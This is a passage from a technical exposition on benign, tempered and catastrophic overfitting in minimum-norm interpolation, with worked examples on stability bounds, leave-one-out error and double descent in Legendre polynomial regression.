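The formula becomes exact as n grows and closely matches experiments even at modest n. Zhou and colleagues prove that E is at most (1 − k/n)⁻²(1 − n/R_k)⁻¹ for any k < n with R_k > n. They also prove that, for any target function, the interpolator's risk is at most E times that of the best-tuned ridge regression.

The table keeps the ten strong directions and n = 1000 but varies the number of weak directions, whose variances always add up to 1. With no signal in the weak directions, the excess risk from noise is close to (E − 1)σ².

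| Weak directions | k*/n + n/R_{k*} | E − 1 | Upper bound on E − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

All four models have more parameters than examples and fit every label, but noise adds about 90 times as much test error to the smallest model as to the largest. The upper bound is within a factor of two of the formula in every row. It stays informative at interpolation, but to use it one has to know the eigenvalues of Σ and trust the Gaussian formula.

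### Which spectra pass

For a fixed covariance with infinitely many directions, few spectra qualify. If λ_i = 1/i^α with α > 1, then r_k is about k/(α − 1). To reach bn it needs a k of about (α − 1)bn, so k*/n never goes to zero and the overfitting is not benign. (Early stopping can still give an excess risk that goes to zero, as Xu and colleagues showed.)

If λ_i = 1/(i·log^β i) with β > 1, then r_k is about k·log k/(β − 1), which grows slightly faster than k. This is just fast enough for overfitting to be benign, because k*/n and n/R_{k*} both fall like 1/log n. That decline is so slow that halving the error from the noise requires squaring the sample size, for instance from a thousand examples to a million. If β ≤ 1, the eigenvalues sum to infinity and the theorem doesn't apply. The usual Legendre polynomials, whose eigenvalues fall like 1/i, lie close to this boundary.

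Bartlett and colleagues regard a large but finite number of directions as the more typical setting for benign overfitting. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, as e^(−i/10), then r_k is about 10 for every k, and the interpolator fails. Adding a little independent noise to every feature can prevent this. If that noise has a total variance of 1 spread over far more than n directions, then with n = 1000 and b close to 1, k* is about 70, and the label noise adds roughly 0.07σ² to the error. If the added variance totalled only e^(−100), however, k* would exceed 1000 and the benefit would disappear.

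### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their expected risk as n goes to infinity with the data distribution fixed. Overfitting is benign if the risk tends to the best possible value, tempered if it tends to a finite value above that, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the error rate tends to that of random guessing.

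They used the same Gaussian formula to classify overfitting in minimum-norm kernel regression, which is linear regression on the kernel's eigenfunctions. The 1/(i·log^β i) spectrum is benign, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. For 1/i^α, the sum of the L_i² tends to (1 − 1/α)n, so E tends to α and the risk to ασ². Overfitting is therefore tempered, with an excess risk of (α − 1)σ². Spectra that decay as fast as i^(−log i) are catastrophic.

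The Laplace kernel in d dimensions has α = 1 + 1/d, so its excess risk tends to σ²/d, or 0.1σ² for d = 10. The same holds for the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks when training barely changes their internal features. The Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically without a ridge penalty. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel in a fixed dimension whose spectrum decays slowly enough for overfitting to be benign.

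The looseness of a stability bound matters less in the tempered class, where the excess risk is itself of order σ². With α = 2, a bound that is twice the true generalisation gap guarantees an excess risk of at most 3σ², which is three times the true value.

Mallinar and colleagues found that neural networks trained to interpolation were usually tempered. They trained a wide residual network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as n grew. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares several interpolating methods on a synthetic classification task whose lowest possible error is known. A random forest was benign, while the nearest-neighbour rule and a single fully grown decision tree were tempered. A small neural network was also tempered,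 but got worse as n rose from 256 to 4096.

### The class can depend on the loss

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved that the same predictor's overfitting can be tempered under one error measure and catastrophic under another. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one input, drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Among networks of any width that fit the noisy data exactly, they took the one with the smallest weights. Its overfitting is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error, where the probability that the risk exceeds any given constant tends to 1 as n grows.

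The difference comes from spikes between data points. A predictor that joins neighbouring points with straight lines stays within the range of their labels, and its overfitting is tempered. The network with the smallest weights tends to have fewer bends, so it sometimes extends a line past a data point before turning back. If the intervals on both sides of a gap are very short, the lines extended from them can be very steep, and the spike where they meet can be very tall.

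The chance that both neighbouring intervals are shorter than a fraction t of the usual length is of order t², and the spike's height is then of order 1/t. The average p-th power of the height is therefore of order ∫ t^(−p)·t dt near t = 0, which is finite for p < 2 and infinite for p ≥ 2. Squared error corresponds to p = 2, the smallest exponent for which this average is infinite. When the inputs are evenly spaced, spikes can at most double the height, and overfitting is tempered for every p.

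Joshi and colleagues also note that the expected risk over training sets is infinite even for absolute error, because the network extrapolates badly near 0 and 1 on rare datasets. Mallinar and colleagues define catastrophic overfitting using the expected risk, so this would count as catastrophic too.

### How much carries over to trained networks

Whether overfitting is benign depends strongly on input dimension. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) prove that overfitting in two-layer classifiers is tempered for one-dimensional inputs and benign in high dimensions. Many proofs of benign overfitting assume that the n training inputs are almost orthogonal, which requires a dimension of order n² log n, or about 7 million for n = 1000. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reduces this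 to a dimension proportional to n for networks trained by gradient descent on the hinge loss.

In a fixed dimension, smoothness alone does not make overfitting benign. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) considers functions that fit noisy data exactly while keeping their derivatives nearly as small as possible. It proves that, for a range of smoothness levels, the excess risk of these functions stays above a positive constant as the sample size n grows. A smooth function that passes through a badly wrong label must also be wrong in a neighbourhood of that point. Each neighbourhood has a volume of order 1/n, but there are about n of them, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows.

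The linear theory also relies on gradient descent finding the minimum-norm solution, which it does only approximately for networks. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* that, for models with one or two ReLU neurons, the distance between the gradient descent solution and the minimum-norm solution is of order √(n/Σ_i λ_i). However, they assume that r_0 is at least of order n^1.5, whereas benign overfitting in the linear theorem needs r_0 to be small compared with n, so their result supports the link to minimum norm but does not establish benign overfitting.

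Other optimisers favour other norms. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, note that Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, can lead to the interpolator whose largest weight is as small as possible. They prove that minimising this norm, or many others, can give benign overfitting, but under different conditions on the spectrum.

The choice of interpolator matters a great deal in the example with ten strong and a million weak directions. Suppose one strong feature has a true weight of 1 and the noise is small. The absolute values of a weak feature vector's entries add up to about 800, so the weak features alone can fit all 1000 labels with weights no larger than about 0.04. The interpolator that minimises the largest absolute weight therefore gives the strong feature a weight of at most 0.04 and misses nearly all the signal. For the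 interpolator that minimises the sum of absolute weights, Barzilai and Shamir show that benign overfitting can fail even where it holds for Gaussian features. If the features are random signs times a constant, the excess risk can grow like σ² log n.

Not all experiments on large networks agree with the tempered picture. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 images of cars with random labels. Smaller networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the random labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels, and the result was similar when the random labels were on images of cats and dogs. Mallinar and colleagues, by contrast, found that residual networks trained on house-number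 images with flipped labels did better when stopped early. The findings are partly compatible, because a network can do best at the end of training and still have an excess risk that never vanishes.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analyse a kernel model in which interpolation can be the best stopping point. In high dimensions, its kernel matrix splits into a part that learns a linear rule and a multiple of the identity that fits the random labels, much as in the example with a million weak directions. The identity part again acts like a ridge penalty. If this penalty is too weak, early stopping helps. At the right strength, the interpolating predictor has a lower test error than the predictor at any earlier point in training or from any other kernel in the family they consider. How training might give a neural network this balance remains an open question.

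## Parameters can move far while predictions barely change

In the regression with ten strong and a million weak directions, the stability bound was above 40σ², although the true generalisation gap was about 1.011σ². Part of the looseness comes from the Lipschitz step, which uses the distance the parameters have moved to bound how much a prediction can change. For the minimum-norm interpolator we can calculate both the distance and the change in prediction exactly, and in this example the Lipschitz step allows a change about a thousand times larger than the typical one.

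### What one new example does to the fit

Write φ_i for the feature vector φ(x_i), and let w_{−i} be the minimum-norm interpolator of all the examples except example i. The leave-one-out residual e_i = y_i − φ_iᵀw_{−i} is the error of this fit on the example it has not seen. Let φ_i^⊥ be the part of φ_i that lies outside the span of the other examples' feature vectors, so that it is orthogonal to all of them. Adding example i changes the fit from w_{−i} to w, and three facts determine the change v = w − w_{−i}:

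1. Both w and w_{−i} fit the other examples exactly, so v is orthogonal to their feature vectors.
2. Both w and w_{−i} are combinations of the n feature vectors, so v is too. The only such combinations that satisfy step 1 are multiples of φ_i^⊥.
3. The prediction at x_i has to rise by e_i. Since φ_iᵀφ_i^⊥ = ‖φ_i^⊥‖², the multiple must be e_i/‖φ_i^⊥‖².

Hence

w − w_{−i} = e_i φ_i^⊥/‖φ_i^⊥‖².

The parameters move a distance |e_i|/‖φ_i^⊥‖, and the prediction at a new input x changes by e_i⟨φ(x), φ_i^⊥⟩/‖φ_i^⊥‖².

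For example, suppose the data consist of one example with features (1, 0) and label 1, so that w_{−i} = (1, 0). The new example has features (1, 0.1) and label 1.2. Its residual is 0.2 and φ_i^⊥ is (0, 0.1), so the parameters move by 2, to (1, 2), to correct an error of 0.2. At an input with features (1, 0), the prediction does not change, whereas the Lipschitz step allows a change of 2.

With noisy labels, the average squared distance is at least σ² divided by the largest squared length of a feature vector, however large n is, because e_i² is at least σ² on average and φ_i^⊥ is never longer than φ_i. The change in a typical prediction has no such lower bound, because it also depends on the angle between φ(x) and φ_i^⊥.

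Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so the change is the difference between two vectors of this form. If the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, the change is about √2 times as large as for a single addition.

### Ten strong and a million weak directions

The example has n = 1000, ten features of variance 1 and a million of variance 10⁻⁶. A typical feature vector has squared length 11, with 10 from the strong features and 1 from the weak ones. The other 999 examples cover the ten strong directions so well that φ_i^⊥ keeps only about a thousandth of each strong feature of example i. It keeps almost all of the weak part of φ_i, because that part is nearly orthogonal to the weak parts of the other examples. So ‖φ_i^⊥‖ is close to 1.

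The residual e_i is almost entirely the noise in y_i, so its typical size is σ and the parameters move by about σ. A new input has features of length √11, so the Lipschitz step bounds the change in its prediction by about 3.3σ.

The actual change depends on the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ_i^⊥⟩. The ten strong features contribute 10 × (1/1000)² = 10⁻⁵ to its mean square, and the million weak ones contribute 10⁻⁶. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the typical change in prediction is 0.0033σ.

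These small changes account for all the error that fitting noise adds to the predictions. The prediction is linear in the labels, and label y_i has weight ⟨φ(x), φ_i^⊥⟩/‖φ_i^⊥‖², the same factor that multiplies e_i above. The noise in the n labels is independent, so its contributions to the prediction's variance add up to 1000 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ × σ² = 0.011σ². This agrees with the variance formula for benign overfitting.

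The table uses the same ten strong directions, but the number of weak ones grows as n² while their variances still add up to 1.

| n | Weak directions | Distance between parameters | Change the Lipschitz step allows | Typical change in prediction | Excess risk from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | σ | 3.3σ | 0.0033σ | 0.011σ² |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | σ | 3.3σ | 0.00033σ | 0.0011σ² |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | σ | 3.3σ | 0.000033σ | 0.00011σ² |

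The Lipschitz step is tight for the worst input of typical length. If an input's features pointed along φ_i^⊥, its prediction would change by the full 3.3σ, but the data distribution almost never produces such an input. Among the inputs in the data, the new example has its largest effect at x_i, and even there the prediction changes by only e_i, or about σ.

### Leave-one-out error from a single fit

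The same geometry gives every leave-one-out residual without any retraining. The minimum-norm interpolator is w = Xᵀa with a = K⁻¹y. In the sum w_{−i} + e_iφ_i^⊥/‖φ_i^⊥‖², the vector φ_i appears only through φ_i^⊥, where its coefficient is 1, so a_i = e_i/‖φ_i^⊥‖². Now set the label of example i to 1 and all the others to 0. Then w_{−i} is zero and e_i is 1, so a_i = 1/‖φ_i^⊥‖². But for these labels K⁻¹y is the i-th column of K⁻¹, so a_i is also (K⁻¹)_ii. Dividing the first expression for a_i by the second gives

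e_i = (K⁻¹y)_i/(K⁻¹)_ii.

In the two-example case above, K⁻¹ has rows (101, −100) and (−100, 100), and the labels are 1 and 1.2. The formula gives e_2 = 20/100 = 0.2, as before, and e_1 = −19/101, or about −0.19. The leave-one-out error is the average of their squares, 0.038, although the training risk is zero.

Averaged over datasets, the leave-one-out error equals the population risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples, because each left-out example is a fresh test point for the model trained without it. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, state this for any held-out share of the data, which includes ordinary cross-validation. The equality holds without assuming smoothness or a bound on how far the parameters move.

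The contrary label that makes uniform stability so large has little effect on the leave-one-out error. If we change the label y_i by Δ, then e_i changes by exactly Δ, since w_{−i} does not depend on y_i. In the example with n = 1000, each of the other residuals changes by only about 0.0033Δ. The average squared residual therefore hardly changes, although one of the thousand may become very large.

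The leave-one-out error also avoids the σ² floor, because it estimates the population risk and not the generalisation gap. Its mean in this example is 1.011σ², and if the noise is Gaussian, its value on one dataset typically differs from that mean by 0.045σ². A fresh test set of 1000 examples would be no more precise. Neither is precise enough on its own to measure an excess risk of 0.011σ², but the estimation error is about a thousand times smaller than the stability bound of 40σ².

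This accuracy depends on the residuals being nearly independent, which the averaging argument doesn't guarantee. The estimate can also be biased near the interpolation threshold, where one example makes a large difference. In the earlier regression on randomly chosen features, the expected risk with p = 42 features was 25.44 for n = 40. The same formula gives 12.74 for n = 39, so the leave-one-out error would average about half the true risk.

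### Minimum norm and leave-one-out stability

Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2022) use this kind of argument in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution maximizes stability* to compare the minimum-norm interpolator with other exact fits. They measure leave-one-out stability, the expected rise in loss at an example when the algorithm trains without it. For an interpolating model, this is the average of e_i², which equals the expected population risk after training on n − 1 examples, so a small value guarantees good predictions.

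Any interpolator can be written as w + v, where w is the minimum-norm one and Xv = 0. Suppose the algorithm adds v when it trains on all the data and v′ when it trains without example i. Rangamani and colleagues bound the distance between the two fits by

‖y‖/√μ_n + 2‖v − v′‖ + ‖v′‖,

where μ_n is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The bound is smallest when v and v′ are both zero, which is the minimum-norm choice. A bound on the loss follows because the squared loss is Lipschitz on any bounded region.

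Rangamani and colleagues conclude that, among interpolating solutions, the minimum-norm one has the best test error unless one knows something more about the problem. Their theorem proves less than this, because it minimises an upper bound and not the error itself. In their simulation, they generated noise-free labels from a true parameter vector w*, with n = 200 examples and 1000 Gaussian features of equal variance. Test error rose steadily as they added longer and longer vectors v to the minimum-norm solution. But w* also fits the labels exactly, and its population risk is zero even though its norm is larger. Minimum norm is a sensible default when nothing points towards a better interpolator.

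The bound is also numerically loose. In the example with a million weak directions, ‖y‖ is at least 32σ from the noise alone and μ_n is about 0.95, so the bound on the distance is at least 32σ, while the true distance is σ. The bound in the 2020 version of the paper also contained the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K, and it exceeds a million σ for this example.

A remark in the 2022 version gives the exact change as the projection of w onto the direction of φ_i^⊥, but then bounds it by ‖w‖, to which the noise contributes about 31σ. This bound is still loose by a factor of √n, because the 1000 directions φ_i^⊥ are nearly orthogonal here and each accounts for only about a thousandth of ‖w‖².

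Rangamani and colleagues describe their result as qualitative and advise readers to be sceptical of its numerical value. For equal-variance features with n/p tending to a constant γ, they calculate that the squared bound tends to γ/(1 − √γ)² rather than zero. This limit omits the length of the feature vectors, which the theorem treats as a constant. In this setting their squared length is about p, so the bound on the loss tends to infinity as p grows.

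### Parameter distance in deep networks

In linear regression, a large parameter distance can be harmless. Whether trained networks behave the same way is an experimental question. Hardt and colleagues measured how the distance changes over training time, but to explain why more data helps, the distance would also have to shrink as n grows.

Karp, Neyshabur and Mohri (2020) tested this in *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*, which Karp's CV lists as a preprint. They trained pairs of 20-layer residual networks on 15,000 to 50,000 images, with 40 pairs at each dataset size. The two networks in a pair had the same initialisation and data order, but their datasets differed in one image. Every network trained for 100,000 steps. To estimate uniform stability, they recorded the largest change in loss on 10,000 test images.

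As a control, they first tested the method on logistic regression, a convex problem, using 800 to 12,800 MNIST images. The parameter distance, the estimated uniform stability and the gap in logistic loss all fell slightly faster than 1/n. This is consistent with the convex theory, which gives a bound proportional to 1/n for a fixed number of steps.

From 15,000 to 50,000 images, a quantity proportional to 1/n would have fallen by 70%. The networks' parameter distance did not fall consistently, and over some ranges it rose. Dividing it by the length of the parameter vectors removed most of the growth but produced no significant decrease. The table converts the power laws fitted to the largest value at each dataset size into percentage falls from 15,000 to 50,000 images.

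| Data and training | Fall in generalisation gap | Fall in largest loss change on a test image |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers, no momentum | 19% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, no momentum | 44% | none |
| CIFAR-10, momentum 0.9 | 34% | 18% |

Fixing the number of steps favours the stability account, because training then makes fewer passes over larger datasets. Small differences between the exponents mean little, because the dataset sizes span only a factor of about three and the curves are fitted to maxima over 40 pairs.

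The table also shows that parameter distance is not the only source of looseness. The largest change in loss on a test image barely fell as n grew, so replacing one training image still had a sizeable effect on some test image. If only the distance were misleading, the loss on test images would have become insensitive to the replacement. Karp and colleagues did not report the average change, which is the quantity that stays small in the regression example.

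They then measured accuracy along the straight line between the two networks' parameters. On SVHN it never dropped. On CIFAR-10 it dropped slightly without momentum and a lot with it. So on SVHN, two networks that were far apart still lay in one connected region of good solutions, much as the interpolators of a linear model do.

In neural networks, though, the distance may also come from sensitivity to small early changes, which linear regression lacks. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. The study perturbed the training process rather than replacing an example, but Hardt and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with replaced examples. When they trained AlexNet on ImageNet, the networks moved apart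 much faster if the differing image came at the start of each pass than if it came at the end. They concluded that stability depends partly on the algorithm usually making some progress before it meets the differing example.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) reports that, on eight standard datasets, the parameter distance rises with both step size and momentum. The convex theory predicts the same trend, but these results do not show whether the distance shrinks as datasets grow.

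### Measuring stability in function space

Karp and colleagues suspected that a useful account of stability in deep learning would compare the functions that networks compute. Katende proposed a framework of this kind in 2026. Let Δ_t be a distance between the predictors from two training runs after t steps, chosen so that a constant times Δ_t bounds the difference in their losses at every test point. Katende assumes that

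Δ_{t+1} ≤ a_tΔ_t + b_t,

where a_t measures how much a training step stretches an existing difference and b_t is the new difference that the replaced example adds. Starting from Δ_0 = 0 and applying the inequality T times gives a bound on the final distance. The certificate is the largest value of this bound over all possible replacements. The convex argument for gradient descent has the same form, with parameter distance as Δ_t, a_t = 1 and b_t = 2η_tL/n.

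This removes the need to bound predictions through parameters, but the suprema over test points and replacements remain, so a certificate for an interpolating model still has the label-flipping problem. The expanded version of Katende's proof sketch for benign regimes, in the appendix, assumes a nearly singular design with the required effect and does not construct one. The conclusion holds without such a design, because with noisy labels even an ordinary replacement raises the loss at the removed example by about e_i². The resulting bound is therefore typically at least of order σ².

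Katende's experiments compute the certificate from parameter distances, so they don't test the function-space version. They use linear regression with n = 256 and p = 512. For gradient descent with a step size of 0.2, the certificate ended at 0.0224, while the root-mean-square difference between the two models' predictions on random inputs was 0.000094. The certificate is about 240 times larger, which again shows that a parameter bound may far exceed the change in predictions.

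Katende reports that larger certificates went with larger test errors, but the evidence is weak. Raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.4 multiplied the certificate by eight but changed the test risk only from 0.060443 to 0.060453. Shuffling the labels also left the test risk at 0.0604, close to the noise variance of 0.0625, which suggests that gradient descent had learned almost nothing from the labels. Most of the evidence comes from the runs with Adam, which ended with a certificate of 28.3 and a test risk of 0.22. Only those runs came close to interpolating, and their excess risk was about 0.16, so the overfitting was not benign.

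For benign interpolators, replacing one training example changes predictions only slightly on average over random inputs. But by the replace-one identity, the change at the replaced example determines the generalisation gap, and the average misses that change. In the example with a million weak directions, the prediction typically changes by 0.005σ at an independent input and by about σ at the replaced example.

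Litman and Guo study gradient descent with very small steps and follow the vector of outputs on the training set. They prove that if training never reduces the loss along some direction in that space, residual error along it cannot affect any test prediction. This is because training outputs can influence test outputs only through the parameters, and errors along such a direction produce no gradient with respect to the parameters. Unlike most kernel theories, the result allows the network's features to change during training.

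They explain benign overfitting as label noise that ends up in these invisible directions. That cannot be exactly right for regression with an invertible kernel matrix, where training reduces the loss in every direction, so none is invisible. In the example with a million weak directions, the noise slightly affects the test predictions because each φ_i^⊥ overlaps slightly with a typical new input.

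## A worked example: regression with Legendre polynomials

Polynomial regression in one variable is the usual classroom example of double descent, and it is simple enough that we can compute the test error, the leave-one-out residuals and the stability bound. It differs from the Gaussian examples in the lengths of its feature vectors, which matter for stability. With many independent Gaussian features of similar variance, φ(x) has nearly the same length for every input, whereas with polynomials it is many times longer for a few inputs near the ends of the interval than for the rest.

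### The features

The Legendre polynomials start with P_0(x) = 1 and P_1(x) = x, and each later one follows from the two before it:

(k + 1)P_{k+1}(x) = (2k + 1)x·P_k(x) − k·P_{k−1}(x).

The Legendre polynomial of degree 2 is P_2(x) = (3x² − 1)/2. On the interval [−1, 1], every Legendre polynomial P_k lies between −1 and 1, and P_k(1) = 1. The polynomials are orthogonal, so the integral of P_jP_k over the interval is 0 when j ≠ k. When j = k, the integral is 2/(2k + 1). If x is uniform on [−1, 1], its density is ½, so E[P_k(x)²] = 1/(2k + 1).

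The model of degree d is f(x) = Σ_k w_kP_k(x), with features φ(x) = (P_0(x), …, P_d(x)) and p = d + 1 parameters. The feature covariance is diagonal, with eigenvalues λ_k = 1/(2k + 1) for k = 0, …, d. The model can fit any labels at n distinct inputs once d ≥ n − 1.

Legendre polynomials are orthogonal over the whole interval, but only approximately orthogonal on a finite sample. *Double Descent in LS*, an online demonstration, evaluates 99 of these polynomials, rescaled to equal length, at 100 equally spaced points. The resulting matrix has about 15 very small singular values, so fits that use nearly all the polynomials are unstable even with all 100 points.

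### Two points by hand

Take d = 2 and two training examples, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The feature vectors are (1, 0, −½) and (1, 1, 1), so the kernel matrix K has rows (1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 3). Its inverse has rows (6/7, −1/7) and (−1/7, 5/14), which gives K⁻¹y = (−1/7, 5/14) and

w = (3/14, 5/14, 6/14), or f(x) = (5x + 9x²)/14.

This parabola passes through both points, so the training risk is 0. Dividing each entry of K⁻¹y by the matching diagonal entry of K⁻¹ gives the leave-one-out residuals, −1/6 and 1. Refitting confirms them. The minimum-norm fit to (1, 1) alone has w = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and predicts 1/6 at x = 0. The fit to (0, 0) alone is zero everywhere, so it misses the label at x = 1 by 1. The leave-one-out error is 37/72, or about 0.51.

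Every parabola through the two points has the form x + c(x² − x), and the basis determines c. If the true function is f(x) = x, with no noise, the population risk is 8c²/15.

| Basis | c | Population risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre, standard scaling | 9/14 | 0.220 |
| Legendre, rescaled so that E[φ_k(x)²] = 1 | 5/8 | 0.208 |
| Powers 1, x, x² | 1/2 | 0.133 |

All three bases describe the same set of parabolas. Gradient descent from zero would interpolate the data in each basis but reach three different functions, because rescaling or mixing the features changes which exact fit has the smallest norm. None of the three is the straight line c = 0, because its parameter vector is longer than the minimum-norm solution's in every basis. The choice of basis matters little at degree 2, but at degree 1,000 it can determine whether the fit resembles the true function at all.

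### Double descent in the degree

At d = n − 1 exactly one polynomial fits the data, so the basis makes no difference, and that polynomial can approximate the true function very badly even without noise. An example is the Runge phenomenon, known since 1901. When a polynomial interpolates a smooth function such as 1/(1 + 25x²) at equally spaced points, its largest error grows without limit as the number of points grows. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, connects this effect to double descent using tanh(10x), sampled without noise at 51 equally spaced points. Least-squares fits improve at first as the degree rises, then get worse beyond about degree 20. At degree 50, where the fit becomes exact, the largest error is above 10⁷. Past that degree, a minimum-norm fit in a different basis, the Chebyshev polynomials, brings the error back down within about eight degrees. The error never goes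 to zero, however, and Trefethen notes that penalising high degrees improves the fit.

The same shape appears with noisy labels. In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) fitted Legendre polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy samples of sin(5x), with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Test error was lowest near degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond degree 30. They conclude that one can get a good model without choosing a degree. However, the improvement they describe at degree 50 is relative to the peak, not to degree 5.

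Much of the example's popularity comes from *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), which fitted noisy samples of a cubic with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that tracked the cubic closely. The text didn't name the basis. A reader pointed out that it was the standard Legendre basis, and that rescaling it to be orthonormal, so that every feature has the same mean square, made the high-degree polynomial overfit badly. The researchers tried this at degree 10,000 and agreed that the result looked quite different, with a fairly smooth curve interrupted by narrow spikes.

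A standard Legendre polynomial of high degree has a small mean square, so it needs a large weight to contribute much. To match the mean square of the constant 1, the degree-10 polynomial needs a weight of √21, or about 4.6. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits the data with low-degree polynomials where it can and uses high-degree ones for the rest.

Lavie and colleagues varied the strength of this preference. They rescaled the polynomials so that the eigenvalues fall like k^(−a), where a = 1 is the standard scaling, and summed the test error over three targets: arctan(x), the ReLU function and a sum of the first 30 polynomials with growing weights. Below the interpolation threshold, the least-squares fit is unique, so a makes no difference, but the degree needs careful tuning. Above the threshold, any sufficiently large degree worked about equally well, and the error was low over a wide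 range of a, so they call the overfitting benign. This finding covers only the degrees they tried, and the behaviour at much larger degrees depends on a.

### Raising the degree with the data fixed

Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Double Descent and Runge Phenomena in Overparametrized Polynomial Interpolation*, study the limit in which the n data points stay fixed and d goes to infinity. They prove that in the orthonormal Legendre basis, and in the Chebyshev basis, the minimum-norm interpolant tends to the zero function in mean square, whatever the labels. In outline, for the orthonormal case:

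1. Put a triangular spike of height y_i and width ε over each input x_i. The resulting function fits the data, and its mean square goes to zero with ε.
2. A polynomial of high enough degree approximates this function closely, and a small correction makes it fit the labels exactly.
3. In an orthonormal basis, the squared length of the parameter vector equals the mean square of the polynomial. The minimum-norm interpolant is at least as short as the polynomial from step 2, so its mean square must also go to zero.

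The fall in error towards this limit can still look like a second descent. If the target suffers from the Runge phenomenon, the error is very large at the threshold and falls to the mean square of the target as d grows. For 1/(1 + 25x²), the mean square is 0.157, but a one-parameter model that predicts the function's mean everywhere has an error of 0.081. Wein and Wojtowytsch prove that a constant fit has a lower error than the limit whenever the average label has the same sign as the true mean and is less than twice as large.

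They conjecture that the interpolant approaches the same limit for the standard Legendre basis, but much more slowly. As d grows, the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix K should converge for typical inputs, while the diagonal entries ‖φ(x_i)‖² grow like ln d. K eventually becomes almost diagonal, so the coefficients a_i in the interpolant f(x) = Σ_i a_i⟨φ(x), φ(x_i)⟩ are about y_i/‖φ(x_i)‖². These coefficients fall like 1/ln d, so the interpolant shrinks too.

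In the plots with 15 equally spaced points and degree 1,000, the standard Legendre fits roughly followed the target functions but were not close to them. The Chebyshev fits were always far off.

When the eigenvalues are k^(−a), the minimum-norm solution penalises a function roughly as a norm on a/2 of its derivatives would. For a above 1, this forces the function to be continuous, so it cannot fit a label with a spike of negligible norm. For a at or below 1 it can, and the standard basis is exactly at a = 1. *A construction of linear bounded interpolatory operators on the torus* (2010) shows the benefit of keeping a above 1. It reports that polynomials minimising a norm of this smoothness type interpolated 1/(1 + 100x²) at equally spaced points and converged to the function, without the Runge phenomenon.

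The order of the limits in n and d also matters. If n goes to infinity first, the fit becomes the best polynomial of degree d, whose error vanishes as d then grows. If d goes to infinity first, the Chebyshev or orthonormal Legendre fit is zero for every n, so the error stays at the mean square of the target. When d is much larger than n, how well the model predicts therefore depends on how much larger d is.

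### Noise and signal at finite degree

The effective ranks from the theory of benign overfitting give an estimate for the standard basis when d is much larger than n. The eigenvalues after the k-th sum to about ½·ln(d/k), and the next eigenvalue is about 1/(2k).

1. The first effective rank, r_k, is therefore about k·ln(d/k). It reaches n when k is about n/ln(d/n), which is k*.
2. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues add up to about 1/(4k), so R_k is about k·ln²(d/k). At k* this is about n·ln(d/n).
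3. Both k*/n and n/R_{k*} are then about 1/ln(d/n), so noise adds roughly σ²/ln(d/n) to the excess risk, up to a constant.

With n = 20 and d = 1,000, this is 0.26σ². Zhou and colleagues' Gaussian formula, which has no unknown constants, gives 0.21σ². The decline is very slow. The same formula gives 0.12σ² for 1,000 examples and degree one million, and 0.06σ² for a million examples and degree 10¹².

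Raising the degree d also shrinks the fitted signal. The many weak high-degree features act like a ridge penalty, and the fit loses a share of about (2k + 1)·ln(d/n)/(2n) of the true weight on P_k, as long as this share is small. Low-degree signal therefore survives while ln d is much smaller than n. With 15 examples, the Gaussian formula predicts that a constant function loses half its height at a degree of about 6 trillion, so the limit that Wein and Wojtowytsch conjecture would be hard to see in a computer experiment.

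The table shows how the scaling affects excess risk when noise and signal are combined. It uses the Gaussian formula with n = 20, d = 1,000, true function f(x) = x and σ² = 0.09. A model that always predicts 0 would have an excess risk of 0.33.

| Eigenvalues | Share of the true line that the fit keeps | Excess risk from noise alone | Total excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (orthonormal) | 2% | 0.02σ² | 0.33 |
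| 1/(2k + 1) (standard) | 70% | 0.21σ² | 0.055 |
| 1/(2k + 1)² | 99% | 1.02σ² | 0.092 |

The orthonormal basis adds little noise to the predictions, but only because those predictions are mostly close to zero. The steepest scaling recovers the line, but its noise term is as large as σ². For this target and sample size, the standard scaling is a good compromise, which is consistent with the wide range of good exponents that Lavie and colleagues found.

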